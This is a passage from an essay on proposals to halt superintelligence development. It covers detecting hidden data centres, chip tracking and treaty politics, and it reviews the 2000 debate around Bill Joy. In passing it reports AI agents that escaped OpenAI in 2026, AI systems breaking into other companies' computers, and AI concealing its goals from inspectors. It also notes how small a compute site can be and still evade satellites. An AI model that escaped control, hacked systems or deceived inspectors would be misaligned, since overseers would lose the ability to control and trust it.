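Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre can be before inspectors can no longer detect it. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, so satellites can usually find it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on a supermarket or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from outside.

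Satellites therefore cannot reliably detect sites smaller than about 600 times the size the MIRI draft tries to control. An undetected site with 1,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ operations in under two weeks. These estimates also assume that nobody is deliberately hiding a site. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with as many as 100,000 H100s, though they thought it would be difficult to conceal.

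A higher limit on training would make the inspectors' job much easier. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a strict limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about 32 years to reach the highest limit. But people could then legally train models with a thousand times as much computing as the lowest limit allows, and nobody knows whether those models would be safe. Scher and colleagues set the low limit below the level they expected to be dangerous, so a cheat who slightly exceeded it would not immediately have a superintelligence.

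Both groups of researchers also want to track chips rather than rely on finding buildings. Public information is enough to trace almost 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. That is still a lot, but AI chips usually last only a few years, and a secret project cannot replace the ones it has if monitors track every new chip.

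The draft treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. The Soviet biological programme suggests that this could be valuable, since a defector revealed what satellites had not, but also that a whistleblower may come forward very late. Pasechnik defected seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and a secret AI project might need only months.

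As in the two-country game, verification can discourage cheating without being perfect, but it has to be quick, because a country gains nothing by discovering a secret project after it has succeeded.

### Countries that refuse

Technical checks work only if governments accept them. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for their treaty, and that the United States would have to give up its lead. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

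The proposed treaty would reward countries that join and penalize those that refuse. Members could keep using and buying AI chips under supervision, while other countries could not buy them. Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to treat this as a provocation. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise if its own territory were bombed.

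The draft also brings back the veto that Baruch tried to remove. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its executive council, and both would have to approve any challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. No single country can do that under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A refusal would look very suspicious, and the other side would still have its spies and its right to act, but it would have to decide whether to attack another nuclear power on suspicion.

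Scher and colleagues expect governments to start with something much smaller, such as sharing information and warning each other about large training runs. The United States and China took a step in this direction in September 2026, when they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) noted that the emergency system for such reports was still not working in mid-November.

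Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding therefore has the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, and it would be even harder to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person or a program made a military decision.

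On 23 November, at a conference in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He did not call for a halt, and he left open who would do the overseeing and what they would be allowed to inspect. A year is very little time to settle such questions, given that negotiators took about twelve years to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

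## Replies that a halt would fail, do harm or was not needed

Few of Joy's critics in 2000 asked how inspectors would enforce a halt. Max More argued that a halt was impossible and that it would be wrong to attempt one. Others thought Joy's fears were premature, or expected society to deal with the dangers as they appeared. The critics also disagreed with one another. More thought nobody could hold back such useful technologies, while John Seely Brown of Xerox and Paul Duguid of Berkeley thought society held technologies back all the time.

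### More's case against relinquishment

More was president of the Extropy Institute, which published his reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), on its website on 7 May. He called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". His argument that it could not work runs roughly as follows:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and AI promise enormous medical and material benefits, as well as new weapons and new defences.
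2. Six billion people, many of them ill or poor, will not all agree to give these up.
3. Governments failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. They would do worse with technologies that are easier to hide.
4. Forcing everyone to comply would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia".
5. In practice, therefore, only responsible people would hold back, and they would have no defence against the rest.

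Max More concluded that open societies should develop these technologies faster and work harder to protect against them. He granted that a runaway superintelligence was a real danger and wanted more thought about how to limit one. He also accepted Kurzweil's idea of giving up a few specific dangerous designs, as long as this was voluntary and safer designs existed.

Step 2 requires more agreement than a halt would need. Most of those six billion people were never going to build an assembler or an AI. A halt to superintelligence in 2026 would need the consent of the governments and companies that control the advanced chips. They may not agree either, but persuading them is a much smaller task than persuading everyone on Earth.

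The nuclear example in step 3 is less discouraging than More thought. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Eight had them when More wrote, and only North Korea has joined them since. Governments failed to prevent the spread of the bomb, but they delayed it for decades in most of the world.

More said little to support step 4 and left the danger of authoritarian control for a separate essay. Enforcement would be more or less oppressive depending on what inspectors have to watch. Counting chips in large data centres would directly affect few people, but Joy's proposed inspections of laboratories and computer networks would affect a great many.

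### Pascal's wager and the cost of holding back

Max More thought Bill Joy was reasoning like Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. In More's view, Joy treated extinction as so terrible that any policy that might prevent it looked worthwhile. More agreed that relinquishment would be right if it cut the risk drastically and required little sacrifice, but he thought it met neither condition.

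The comparison with Pascal's wager is somewhat unfair to Joy. Pascal's argument is suspicious because its infinite reward makes it work however unlikely God's existence is. Joy was worried about a risk of extinction that Leslie had put at 30 percent or more, which is high enough to take seriously without an infinite reward.

More also put the chance of successful worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. His case depends less on that than on his claim that a partial halt makes things worse, because a small chance of success is not by itself a reason not to try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 30 percent if nobody holds back, zero if everybody does, and 40 percent if only the careful do. If *s* is the chance of getting everybody to hold back, and failure leaves only the careful doing so, then trying carries a risk of 40(1 − *s*) percent, which is below 30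 percent only if *s* is above one quarter. If a failed attempt instead left the risk at 30 percent, any chance of success would make trying the safer choice.

The rest of his case is moral. He thought it was wrong to let people go on suffering from diseases that the new technologies could cure, and he called ageing and death a "serial extinction of humanity" that people accept only because they are used to it. He also wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress, and he quoted Nietzsche at some length in support.

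If inspectors could enforce a worldwide halt, More's claims about disagreement and disarmament would no longer apply. The medical benefits and the duty to help the sick would remain. But extinction would kill the sick too, so this duty has to be weighed against the risk, as Bostrom later tried to do with numbers. The duty is a strong reason against a permanent ban on all three technologies, but a much weaker one against a temporary halt to superintelligence that leaves medical research alone.

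More's claim about survival would also remain, but it is harder to turn into a policy. A mountaineer may reasonably risk death for a fuller life, but More's policy would take such a risk on behalf of everybody, including people who don't share his ambitions. A ban would also impose Joy's caution on people like More, though they could at least campaign to repeal it.

### How far behind the followers are

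Drexler had already argued against local suppression in 1986 by claiming that partial restraint disarms the careful. Neither he nor More estimated how long the careful could pause before others overtook them. For AI, people can now measure something close to this by comparing the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with the best open-weight models, which anyone may download. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, according to which nearly all of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

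Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi on 4 November, and it will grow daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

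Other measures give a somewhat longer gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have not seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, which would make the real lead longer.

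If the American leaders stopped completely and the Chinese developers kept up their pace, the lead would probably last between three and ten months. The MIRI researchers' estimate of six months falls within this range. A pause of a few weeks would be fairly safe by this measure. Amodei's proposed waiting period of up to 90 days is almost as long as Kimi's lag, though companies could still improve their models in other ways while they waited. A unilateral pause of one or two years would very likely end the lead.

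But these figures measure how quickly followers reach a level someone else has already reached, and going first may be slower. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly training their models on the output of American ones, @IT reports. To the extent that this is true, an American pause would also slow the Chinese companies. If they advanced at half their usual speed without a leader to copy, they would take about six months to close a 93-day lag. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

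Open models might, however, catch up in roughly a year even if nobody paused. Mozilla estimated that the length of the tasks they can manage doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. It would be unwise to rely on this projection, because the lags that Raschka measured at release have not fallen steadily: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor.

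More was thinking of people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition", and a Chinese technology company is not obviously any of these. Terrorists can download an open-weight model, but the best ones need a lot of hardware to run. Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for Kimi K3. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading closed model, which scored about 63 on the same index. So individuals without access to a data centre are much more than three months behind.

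One incident from 2026 resembles what More feared. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to use leading closed models during a cyberattack, their built-in safety restrictions blocked the requests. The company instead defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model that had no such restrictions. Restraint by careful companies did hamper a defender in this case. But the problem was limits on the use of existing models, which a company could fix by giving trusted defenders wider access, without building a more powerful model.

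More's claim also assumes that whoever has the most advanced technology can use it for protection. This is plausible for vaccines and computer security but false for a superintelligence that its makers cannot control, since such a machine protects nobody. A developer who does not build one gives up no defence, although a rival may still build it.

### The Stanford panel

Several of these arguments had come up on 1 April 2000, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter convened a panel at Stanford University on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Between 700 and 800 people came, according to an eyewitness report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000). Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel with people who took the idea of machine minds seriously, because the day's question was what such minds would mean for humanity.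 The nearly five-hour discussion therefore left out the simplest objection to Joy, that machines will never think.

The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle gave three reasons against relinquishment, according to Craig Kaplan's notes, excerpted in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000): without research, people would not understand the dangers they were discussing; bad people would get the technology anyway; and the technology could save lives. Five weeks later, More made the second and third points. The first holds even if everyone can be trusted to stop. It is also a reason to stop later rather than sooner, as Amodei argued in 2026.

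Merkle distinguished between technologies that mainly help attackers and those that mainly help defenders. Joy asked which kind nanotechnology was, and according to the eyewitness, Merkle avoided the question. The answer matters a great deal to anyone who wants careful developers to stay ahead, because if attack is much easier than defence, their lead may let them retaliate but will not keep them safe.

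Moravec used Joy's own premise to argue that a halt would fail. Because these technologies need no special materials and people can develop them on a small scale, he said, the chance of stopping them is "essentially zero" (organism.earth, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*). Companies would also keep developing them because even a tiny improvement lets one firm grow at another's expense. Moravec recalled a slogan from the 1980s, when American manufacturers were losing to Japanese ones: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate." The argument about competition applies to the AI of 2026 much better than the one about small scale.

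Moravec relied on society's ability to respond to threats. If somebody released an artificial disease, he argued, it might do considerable damage, but a thousand times as many people would work on a remedy as had created the disease. This argument has some force for diseases, which take weeks or months to spread. It is much less reassuring about a superintelligence, because the people trying to stop it would be slower and less able than it was.

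The other speakers were mostly less certain. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, compared robots to children, whom parents must eventually let go, and suggested training robots to be good citizens. He expected many kinds of machine intelligence that would free people without replacing them. John Holland, a computer scientist who had pioneered programs that evolve, compared the situation to the wartime atomic bomb project and wanted bodies to regulate the technologies and promote discussion of their dangers. He mainly wanted to avoid irreversible mistakes. Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software, and the audience laughed. Within half an hour Kurzweil conceded that going ahead at full speed with everything was probably naive.

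### Bad software as a safeguard

Holland also doubted that software was improving nearly as fast as hardware. Michael Dertouzos of MIT made a similar point in a reply to Joy, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, built his essay *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) around this point. He accepted that a cheap computer might be a million times faster in about thirty years, but somebody would have to write the program that started an intelligence explosion, and he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people could.

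Lanier thought software might even be getting worse. Ten years earlier, a program that indexed the files on his laptop had taken about an hour. By 2000 his laptop was far faster, but the same job took all night. One reason was that doubling the size of a problem often much more than doubles the work. Another was brittleness, his term for the way one small incompatibility between old and new code can bring down the whole system. Big programs have a great many such incompatibilities. Lanier concluded that these maddening faults were the best insurance humanity had. He was more afraid that the very rich would buy themselves near-immortality and become almost a separate species.

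John Koza, another of the Stanford speakers, had contrary evidence that a method that had seemed weak might only have lacked computing power. Koza had invented genetic programming, in which a computer breeds programs by trial and selection, and he measured the computation it used in "brain-seconds" of 10¹⁵ operations each. The method began to produce results comparable to human work when it could use one to three brain-seconds. By the same measure, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 95 brain-years of computation.

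Lanier briefly considered scaling up neural networks, the approach that later succeeded. He wrote that some of his colleagues imagined running a neural network on an ordinary Linux computer and waiting for Moore's law to make it big enough to produce an insight. He objected that the parts of a system that change quickly never change very much. His example was germs, which soon adapt to a new drug but take a very long time to evolve into owls.

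In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says developers now build AI by using a large computer to train a network to predict text, then applying further techniques to bring out particular abilities. This method produced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation. The newest models have what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Lanier may have been right that people could not write an intelligent program by hand, but developers got these abilities by training networks instead.

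The software for training AI has also improved faster than the hardware. By the estimate the MIRI researchers used, its efficiency triples each year, while Lanier's version of Moore's law, a doubling every eighteen months, gives an annual gain of about 1.6 times. Better methods can matter even when the underlying network hardly changes. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's networks barely got better at prediction in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason.

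The faults in ordinary software that Lanier saw as insurance have also become a risk. Any of them could let in an attacker, including a capable AI like the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026.

The way developers build AI also weakens the hope, shared by several of Joy's critics, that people could enhance themselves along with machines. One of them, More, wanted people to absorb AI into their own minds and bodies so that humans and machines would not come into conflict. The engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel thought humanity would most likely muddle through with only a few major catastrophes. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) argued that if people learn enough about intelligence to give it to machines, they will also learn how to increase their own. But people learned to train intelligent machines without understanding intelligence. Pachocki calls the process less interpretable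 than older ways of building software, and it does not show people how to improve their own brains.

### Society as a brake

Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they argued that Joy saw the technology clearly but not the governments, courts, markets and protesters around it. In the 1950s, futurists had expected a nuclear reactor in every home, but accidents, protests, regulation and treaties slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". A year before Joy's essay, genetically modified food had seemed just as unstoppable. Then consumers boycotted it, and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

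They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that they treated every step after the first as trivial. They said Joy had gone from computer simulations of tiny machines to swarms of them running out of control, and from molecules that copy themselves to a species of robots. A longer version of their reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), adds that in 1974 experts had predicted 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, when there were actually about 100.

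Brown and Duguid were very confident that robots were not yet a threat. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They argued that robots would not threaten society until they could do such things as survive a committee meeting or "engineer a cartel". In the longer version, they cited a poll at a 2000 robotics conference in which experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five.

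Later events have undermined this part of the reply most. Machines could converse fluently by 2022. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was solving extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what its users wanted. Brown and Duguid were therefore partly right that judgement would be harder for machines than calculation, but they were wrong to find this reassuring. An AI that is very good at reaching goals but poor at understanding which goals people meant may be more dangerous than one that is bad at both.

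Raj Reddy, who founded the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, did not believe that society would spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*. This social forecast also held up poorly. By September 2026, investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to a trillion dollars, and both were trying to build machines that exceed human abilities, though usually not robots.

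The warning about counting to a million has held up better. Nobody has taken the large step from simulated assemblers to real ones. In AI, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have extrapolated too far from benchmark results. Data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do reliably at OpenAI grew much more slowly than prominent forecasts had implied. This is a good reason to doubt early dates for superintelligence, but it does not mean that the later steps are impossible, and Naam calls AI's present abilities impressive.

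Brown and Duguid's main claim, that society can slow a technology, is true but needs limits. They and More drew opposite conclusions from nuclear history because they looked at different parts of it. Public opposition did a lot to slow the spread of nuclear power stations, which need local permission and have to compete with coal and gas. It had much less effect on nuclear weapons, which governments build in secret because they fear one another. Advanced AI is both a commercial product and a source of military power, so customers and voters may be able to restrain some uses of it without stopping the race between states.

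Opposition to genetically modified food also had uneven results. It kept most genetically modified crops out of European fields, but farmers worldwide planted about 44 million hectares of them in 2000 and roughly 200 million by the early 2020s. A ban at home is a fairly good result for people who dislike a food, but it isn't enough to protect them from a machine that might endanger everyone.

Social restraints on a technology also tend to come after an accident. People turned against nuclear power partly because of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were frightening but left nearly everyone alive to respond. Brown and Duguid's argument is therefore strongest for dangers that give such warnings. OpenAI's escaped agents may have been one, as the employees' open letter followed a week later. But the worst outcome may come without a survivable accident first, and Holland most wanted to avoid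 this sort of mistake.

They also argued that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, so people can control it by controlling those surroundings. They had germs and tiny machines in mind, but the argument has become more useful with time because it applies rather well to AI, which cannot run without chips and electricity. The proposals to track every advanced chip rest on the same idea.

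Brown and Duguid supported some kinds of policy. In 2001 they denied that they were encouraging complacency and called for "radically new institutions", like those that governments had created for atomic energy. They thought Joy's reliance on scientists refusing dangerous work was far too weak. They also warned that exaggerated fears can cause harm, citing Thomas Malthus, whose prediction that population would outrun food helped to justify harsh laws against the poor.

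Sid Karin, who directed a national partnership for supercomputing, also did not say that nothing needed doing. In July 2000 he rejected most of Joy's analysis but called the discussion invaluable. He asked why Joy had left out computers themselves, which already raised hard questions about privacy. Vets were putting identity chips in pets, and he wondered whether parents would want them in small children. He thought the engineers who develop a technology have a professional duty to consider its effects and explain its benefits, rather than leave this to politicians and professional ethicists. The AI company employees who signed the open letter of 2026 did roughly what he had asked, though they also wanted the government's help.

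Brown and Duguid hoped that Joy would prove to be a "self-unfulfilling" prophet, whose warning moves people to prevent what he predicts. They also counted Malthus as one, which doesn't fit their own account of him. Better farming and the move to cities raised food production and made families smaller, and the main policy his warning inspired was cruel. Their hope is reasonable, but it depends on people taking the warning seriously and choosing a good response.

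Lanier thought that treating technology as if it developed by itself was "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", since people who believe they have no choice stop looking for one. His forecast about software failed, but this objection does not depend on it. The objection applies to Moravec's "essentially zero" and to More's claim that nobody can prevent the rise of non-biological intelligence. Both described competition as leaving people no choice, but the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that it leaves them some, at least for a few weeks.

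## Narrow bans and voluntary guidelines, 2000

Max More opposed a general halt but was willing to give up a few specific designs. Kurzweil built his reply to Joy, *Promise and Peril*, around the same idea. He agreed with Joy on more points than most other critics did. He expected self-copying machines and robots smarter than people, and he often defended Joy against those who thought them impossible. According to Kurzweil, they disagreed only about "the granularity of relinquishment", or how large a piece of technology to give up at a time.

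### At what level to give something up

Kaczynski wanted people to renounce all modern technology, and Joy wanted to stop whole lines of research. Kurzweil wanted to give up only particular dangerous designs and capabilities, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His argument against anything broader runs roughly as follows:

1. Benefits and dangers come from the same knowledge. Biotechnology gave people human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and it will soon let a routine laboratory create a pathogen worse than an atomic bomb.
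2. Fields have no clear edges. Nanotechnology is simply where a long trend towards smaller parts leads, and a great many projects with different goals are following that trend.
3. Abandoning a field would deny treatment to millions of sick people and would be "economic suicide" for whoever did it.
4. Some people would continue in secret, free of ethics and regulation, and the least responsible of them would have a monopoly on the dangerous skills.

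In support of step 1, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's claim that people cannot get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep only the good ones. But if Kaczynski was right, Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment is impossible too, because it consists of doing exactly that. Kurzweil's argument requires that the good and bad parts be inseparable within a whole field of technology but separable when engineers design a particular machine. That is quite plausible, though somebody has to show it for each technology. The same chemistry might produce a replicator that can survive outdoors and one that can't, and an engineer can choose between them.

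Step 4 also counts against narrow bans, because people can build a single forbidden design in secret too. But a narrow ban leaves more people able to respond. A country that banned only certain pathogens would still have biologists to make a vaccine against a criminal's pathogen, while one that gave up biotechnology would have none. This is probably Kurzweil's best reason for keeping bans narrow, though it matters less for work that is hard to do in secret, such as training the largest AI models.

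Kurzweil didn't think narrow bans would be enough, so he also called for professional ethics, oversight by regulators, "immune" defences designed for each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. The surveillance would have to be broad, because to find one person working on a forbidden design, the police would have to watch many people who are not. Kurzweil noted that intelligence agencies were already scanning telephone calls for particular words, and that the FBI's email-monitoring system, Carnivore, was contentious. He called the balance between privacy and protection a profound challenge but didn't propose where to strike it. He and Joy therefore disagreed much more about what to forbid than about how closely to watch people.

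### The computer-virus analogy

Kurzweil offered the computer virus as a test case, a self-copying program that had not existed a few decades earlier. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they might destroy the networks they infected. Instead, programmers developed defences that worked fairly well. Kurzweil put the damage at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks.

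Even if that figure is right, it is an average, which is a poor guide to the worst case. An average loss of a tenth of 1 percent a year could be a small, steady reduction in the benefit, or it could be a tenth of 1 percent chance each year of losing everything, which adds up to almost 10 percent over a century.

The defences also depended on somebody being infected first. Antivirus companies in 2000 largely relied on analysing samples of a new virus from infected computers, then sending their other customers a way to recognise it. In May of that year the ILOVEYOU worm reached millions of computers within days. Many victims could clean their machines and restore their files from copies, but nobody can restore a biosphere that way, so a defence developed after the first failure is of little use if that failure is fatal.

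Kurzweil expected the objection that computer viruses don't kill people, and he thought it strengthened his case. He argued that because viruses aren't deadly, more people write them and defenders are relaxed about them. Something deadly would have fewer authors and meet a "vastly more intense" response. Both claims are plausible, but a single author may be enough. The defenders would also probably be too slow against a superintelligence, as would the many people Moravec expected to work on a remedy for an artificial disease.

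### The Foresight Guidelines

Kurzweil's main example of fine-grained relinquishment was the Foresight Institute's Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology. Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and others drafted the guidelines after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and the institute published them on 14 June 2000. Joy had suggested improvements at a discussion of the draft in May, a month after his essay appeared, including a requirement that developers buy insurance, an idea he presented at the TED conference six years later.

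These are the main rules in the text that the Foresight Institute published:

- Artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- Designers should build in safety mechanisms, such as a fuel that doesn't exist in nature, a fixed termination date, or a need for instructions broadcast from outside.
- A device that carries its own plans should encrypt them so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. A damaged copy then fails, instead of becoming a slightly different machine that works.
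- Replicating systems should leave records that let people trace them.
- Developers should share the means of making such machines only with responsible people who accept the Guidelines. Anyone may have the finished products, unless they endanger global security.

Only the rule about copying in nature is a flat prohibition. The drafters merely "discouraged" evolution in self-replicating systems and mutation outside sealed laboratories.

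Researchers and companies were to follow the Guidelines voluntarily. Certified developers might get cheaper insurance, and those who refused should, "if possible", have worse access to patents, technology and markets. Jim Von Ehr, who ran Zyvex, the nanotechnology company where Merkle worked, expected professional ethics to compel developers to sign up. In the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), he proposed that funders, "even military ones", require a pledge to follow the rules before paying for advanced work. The drafters thought later versions might add laboratory certificates, random inspections and legal penalties.

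Shutting out developers who refuse to follow the Guidelines works only while those who comply have something the others need. A rival with its own assemblers could ignore the rules. Like Drexler's active shield, the Guidelines therefore depended on careful developers staying ahead.

The drafters took encouragement from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Privately funded laboratories kept submitting their plans for review although they didn't have to. But biologists could already do the experiments the rules covered, so they learned from the results and relaxed the rules over time. Nobody could learn anything comparable about assemblers, and Zyvex gave up little by promising good behaviour with a machine that was still decades away. Nobody has yet built one, so nobody has had much reason to break the guidelines.

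The drafters endorsed no treaty. They argued that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave development to the 0.01 percent who evaded it. By this reasoning, a ban is worthless unless it is perfect. But if only one researcher in ten thousand continued, progress would probably be far slower than with the whole field at work, although those who stopped would also learn less about defence. The same reasoning would count even more strongly against voluntary guidelines, which would surely be less than 99.99 percent effective. The drafters were more reasonable elsewhere in the document, where they accepted that enforcement would be "inherently imperfect" but thought that unpredictable inspections and swift penalties might still be better than the alternatives. By that standard, an imperfect treaty might be worth having too.

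### Merkle's broadcast architecture

One of the built-in safeguards, the need for broadcast instructions, came from a design that Merkle called the broadcast architecture. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain that most earlier designs for self-copying machines, including Drexler's assembler of 1986, carried a full set of plans inside each machine, as living things do. Merkle's design works differently:

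1. Engineers separate the "constructor", which builds things, from the computer that holds the plans.
2. One central computer, large enough for people to see and control, stores all the plans.
3. It sends simple instructions to a vast number of constructors at once, for example as pulses of pressure in the fluid around them.
4. Each constructor carries out every instruction as it arrives, without storing the plans. Together the instructions may tell it to build a product or another constructor.
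5. When the signal stops, the constructors stop. One that escapes has no instructions to follow and can't copy itself.

The constructors are also smaller and simpler because they need no memory for the plans. People can switch them quickly to a new product. Freitas and Merkle called the design "inherently safe".

Kurzweil thought the broadcast architecture was impossible in biology, but Freitas and Merkle wrote that living cells already use it. A cell's nucleus holds the DNA and sends copies of its instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins. Both statements make sense, because a ribosome can't reproduce without the nucleus, but a whole cell can reproduce because it contains both. The design's safety therefore comes from keeping the transmitter outside the machines that copy themselves.

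The broadcast architecture protects well against accidents but much less well against someone who wants to do harm. That person could build another transmitter, give the constructors a memory, or seize the central computer and command all its constructors at once.

The Foresight Institute later moved even further from free-living replicators. A revised version of its Guidelines compared a machine removed from its manufacturing system to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

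### What AI developers could leave out

A closed model is the nearest thing in AI to a broadcast architecture. Its "weights", the numbers it learned in training, correspond to the plans. Users send questions and get answers but never receive the weights, so the company can cut them off. An open-weight model is more like a replicator that carries its own plans. Once many people have the weights, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, as The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* points out.

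But Merkle's constructors are safe because they are unintelligent and people control the computer that directs them. With a superhuman AI, the central computer is itself the danger. Keeping the weights in one place helps against careless or malicious customers, but it doesn't stop an AI from breaking into other systems or persuading its keepers to help it.

An AI rule like Foresight's rule on replication would have to target a feature that developers can leave out. Self-copying is one candidate, but an AI could be dangerous without it. The abilities that would make a superintelligence hard to control include planning, programming and persuasion, and customers pay for all three. Using AI to develop better AI, which the Future of Life Institute wanted to limit in September 2026, is a more promising target. But it takes much the same programming skill that companies sell, so a rule would have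 to restrict how people use a model rather than how they build it.

According to McCullagh's Wired News article *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001), Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI to become the equivalent of Foresight's. His book-length treatise, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), provided the background to them. Foresight's nanotechnologists wanted engineers to leave out a dangerous ability, whereas Yudkowsky wanted AI developers to put in a lasting concern for people. An inspector could check fairly easily whether a machine needs an artificial fuel, but it is much harder to check what goals an AI has, especially if it knows which answers the inspector is looking for. Yudkowsky saw that good behaviour in easy conditions proves little, and told McCullagh that "any damn fool" could design an AI that is friendly if nothing goes wrong.

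Academic researchers showed little interest. One well-known researcher, whom McCullagh did not name, called the treatise "worthless speculation" and asked to hear back when there was running code. Alon Halevy of the University of Washington told McCullagh that building a reasonably intelligent system was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. His prediction has not held up well. By 2026 developers had built systems that could do advanced mathematics, but they could not reliably stop those systems from breaking into other companies' computers. Hibbard (2003) complained in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the institute had neglected the political process.

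McCullagh also mentioned Foresight's idea of supplying nanotechnology hardware only to companies that follow the rules. The same approach would have been useless for AI in 2001 but could work much better in 2026 because the leading developers all depend on scarce chips.

### Removing hacking skills from Kimi

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried something close to fine-grained relinquishment. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training but kept general programming material. The Indian Express reported that the released model scored 81.0 percent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

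The model therefore failed 19 percent of the test instead of 9.5 percent, twice as much. But the previous model scored only 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. The filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth.

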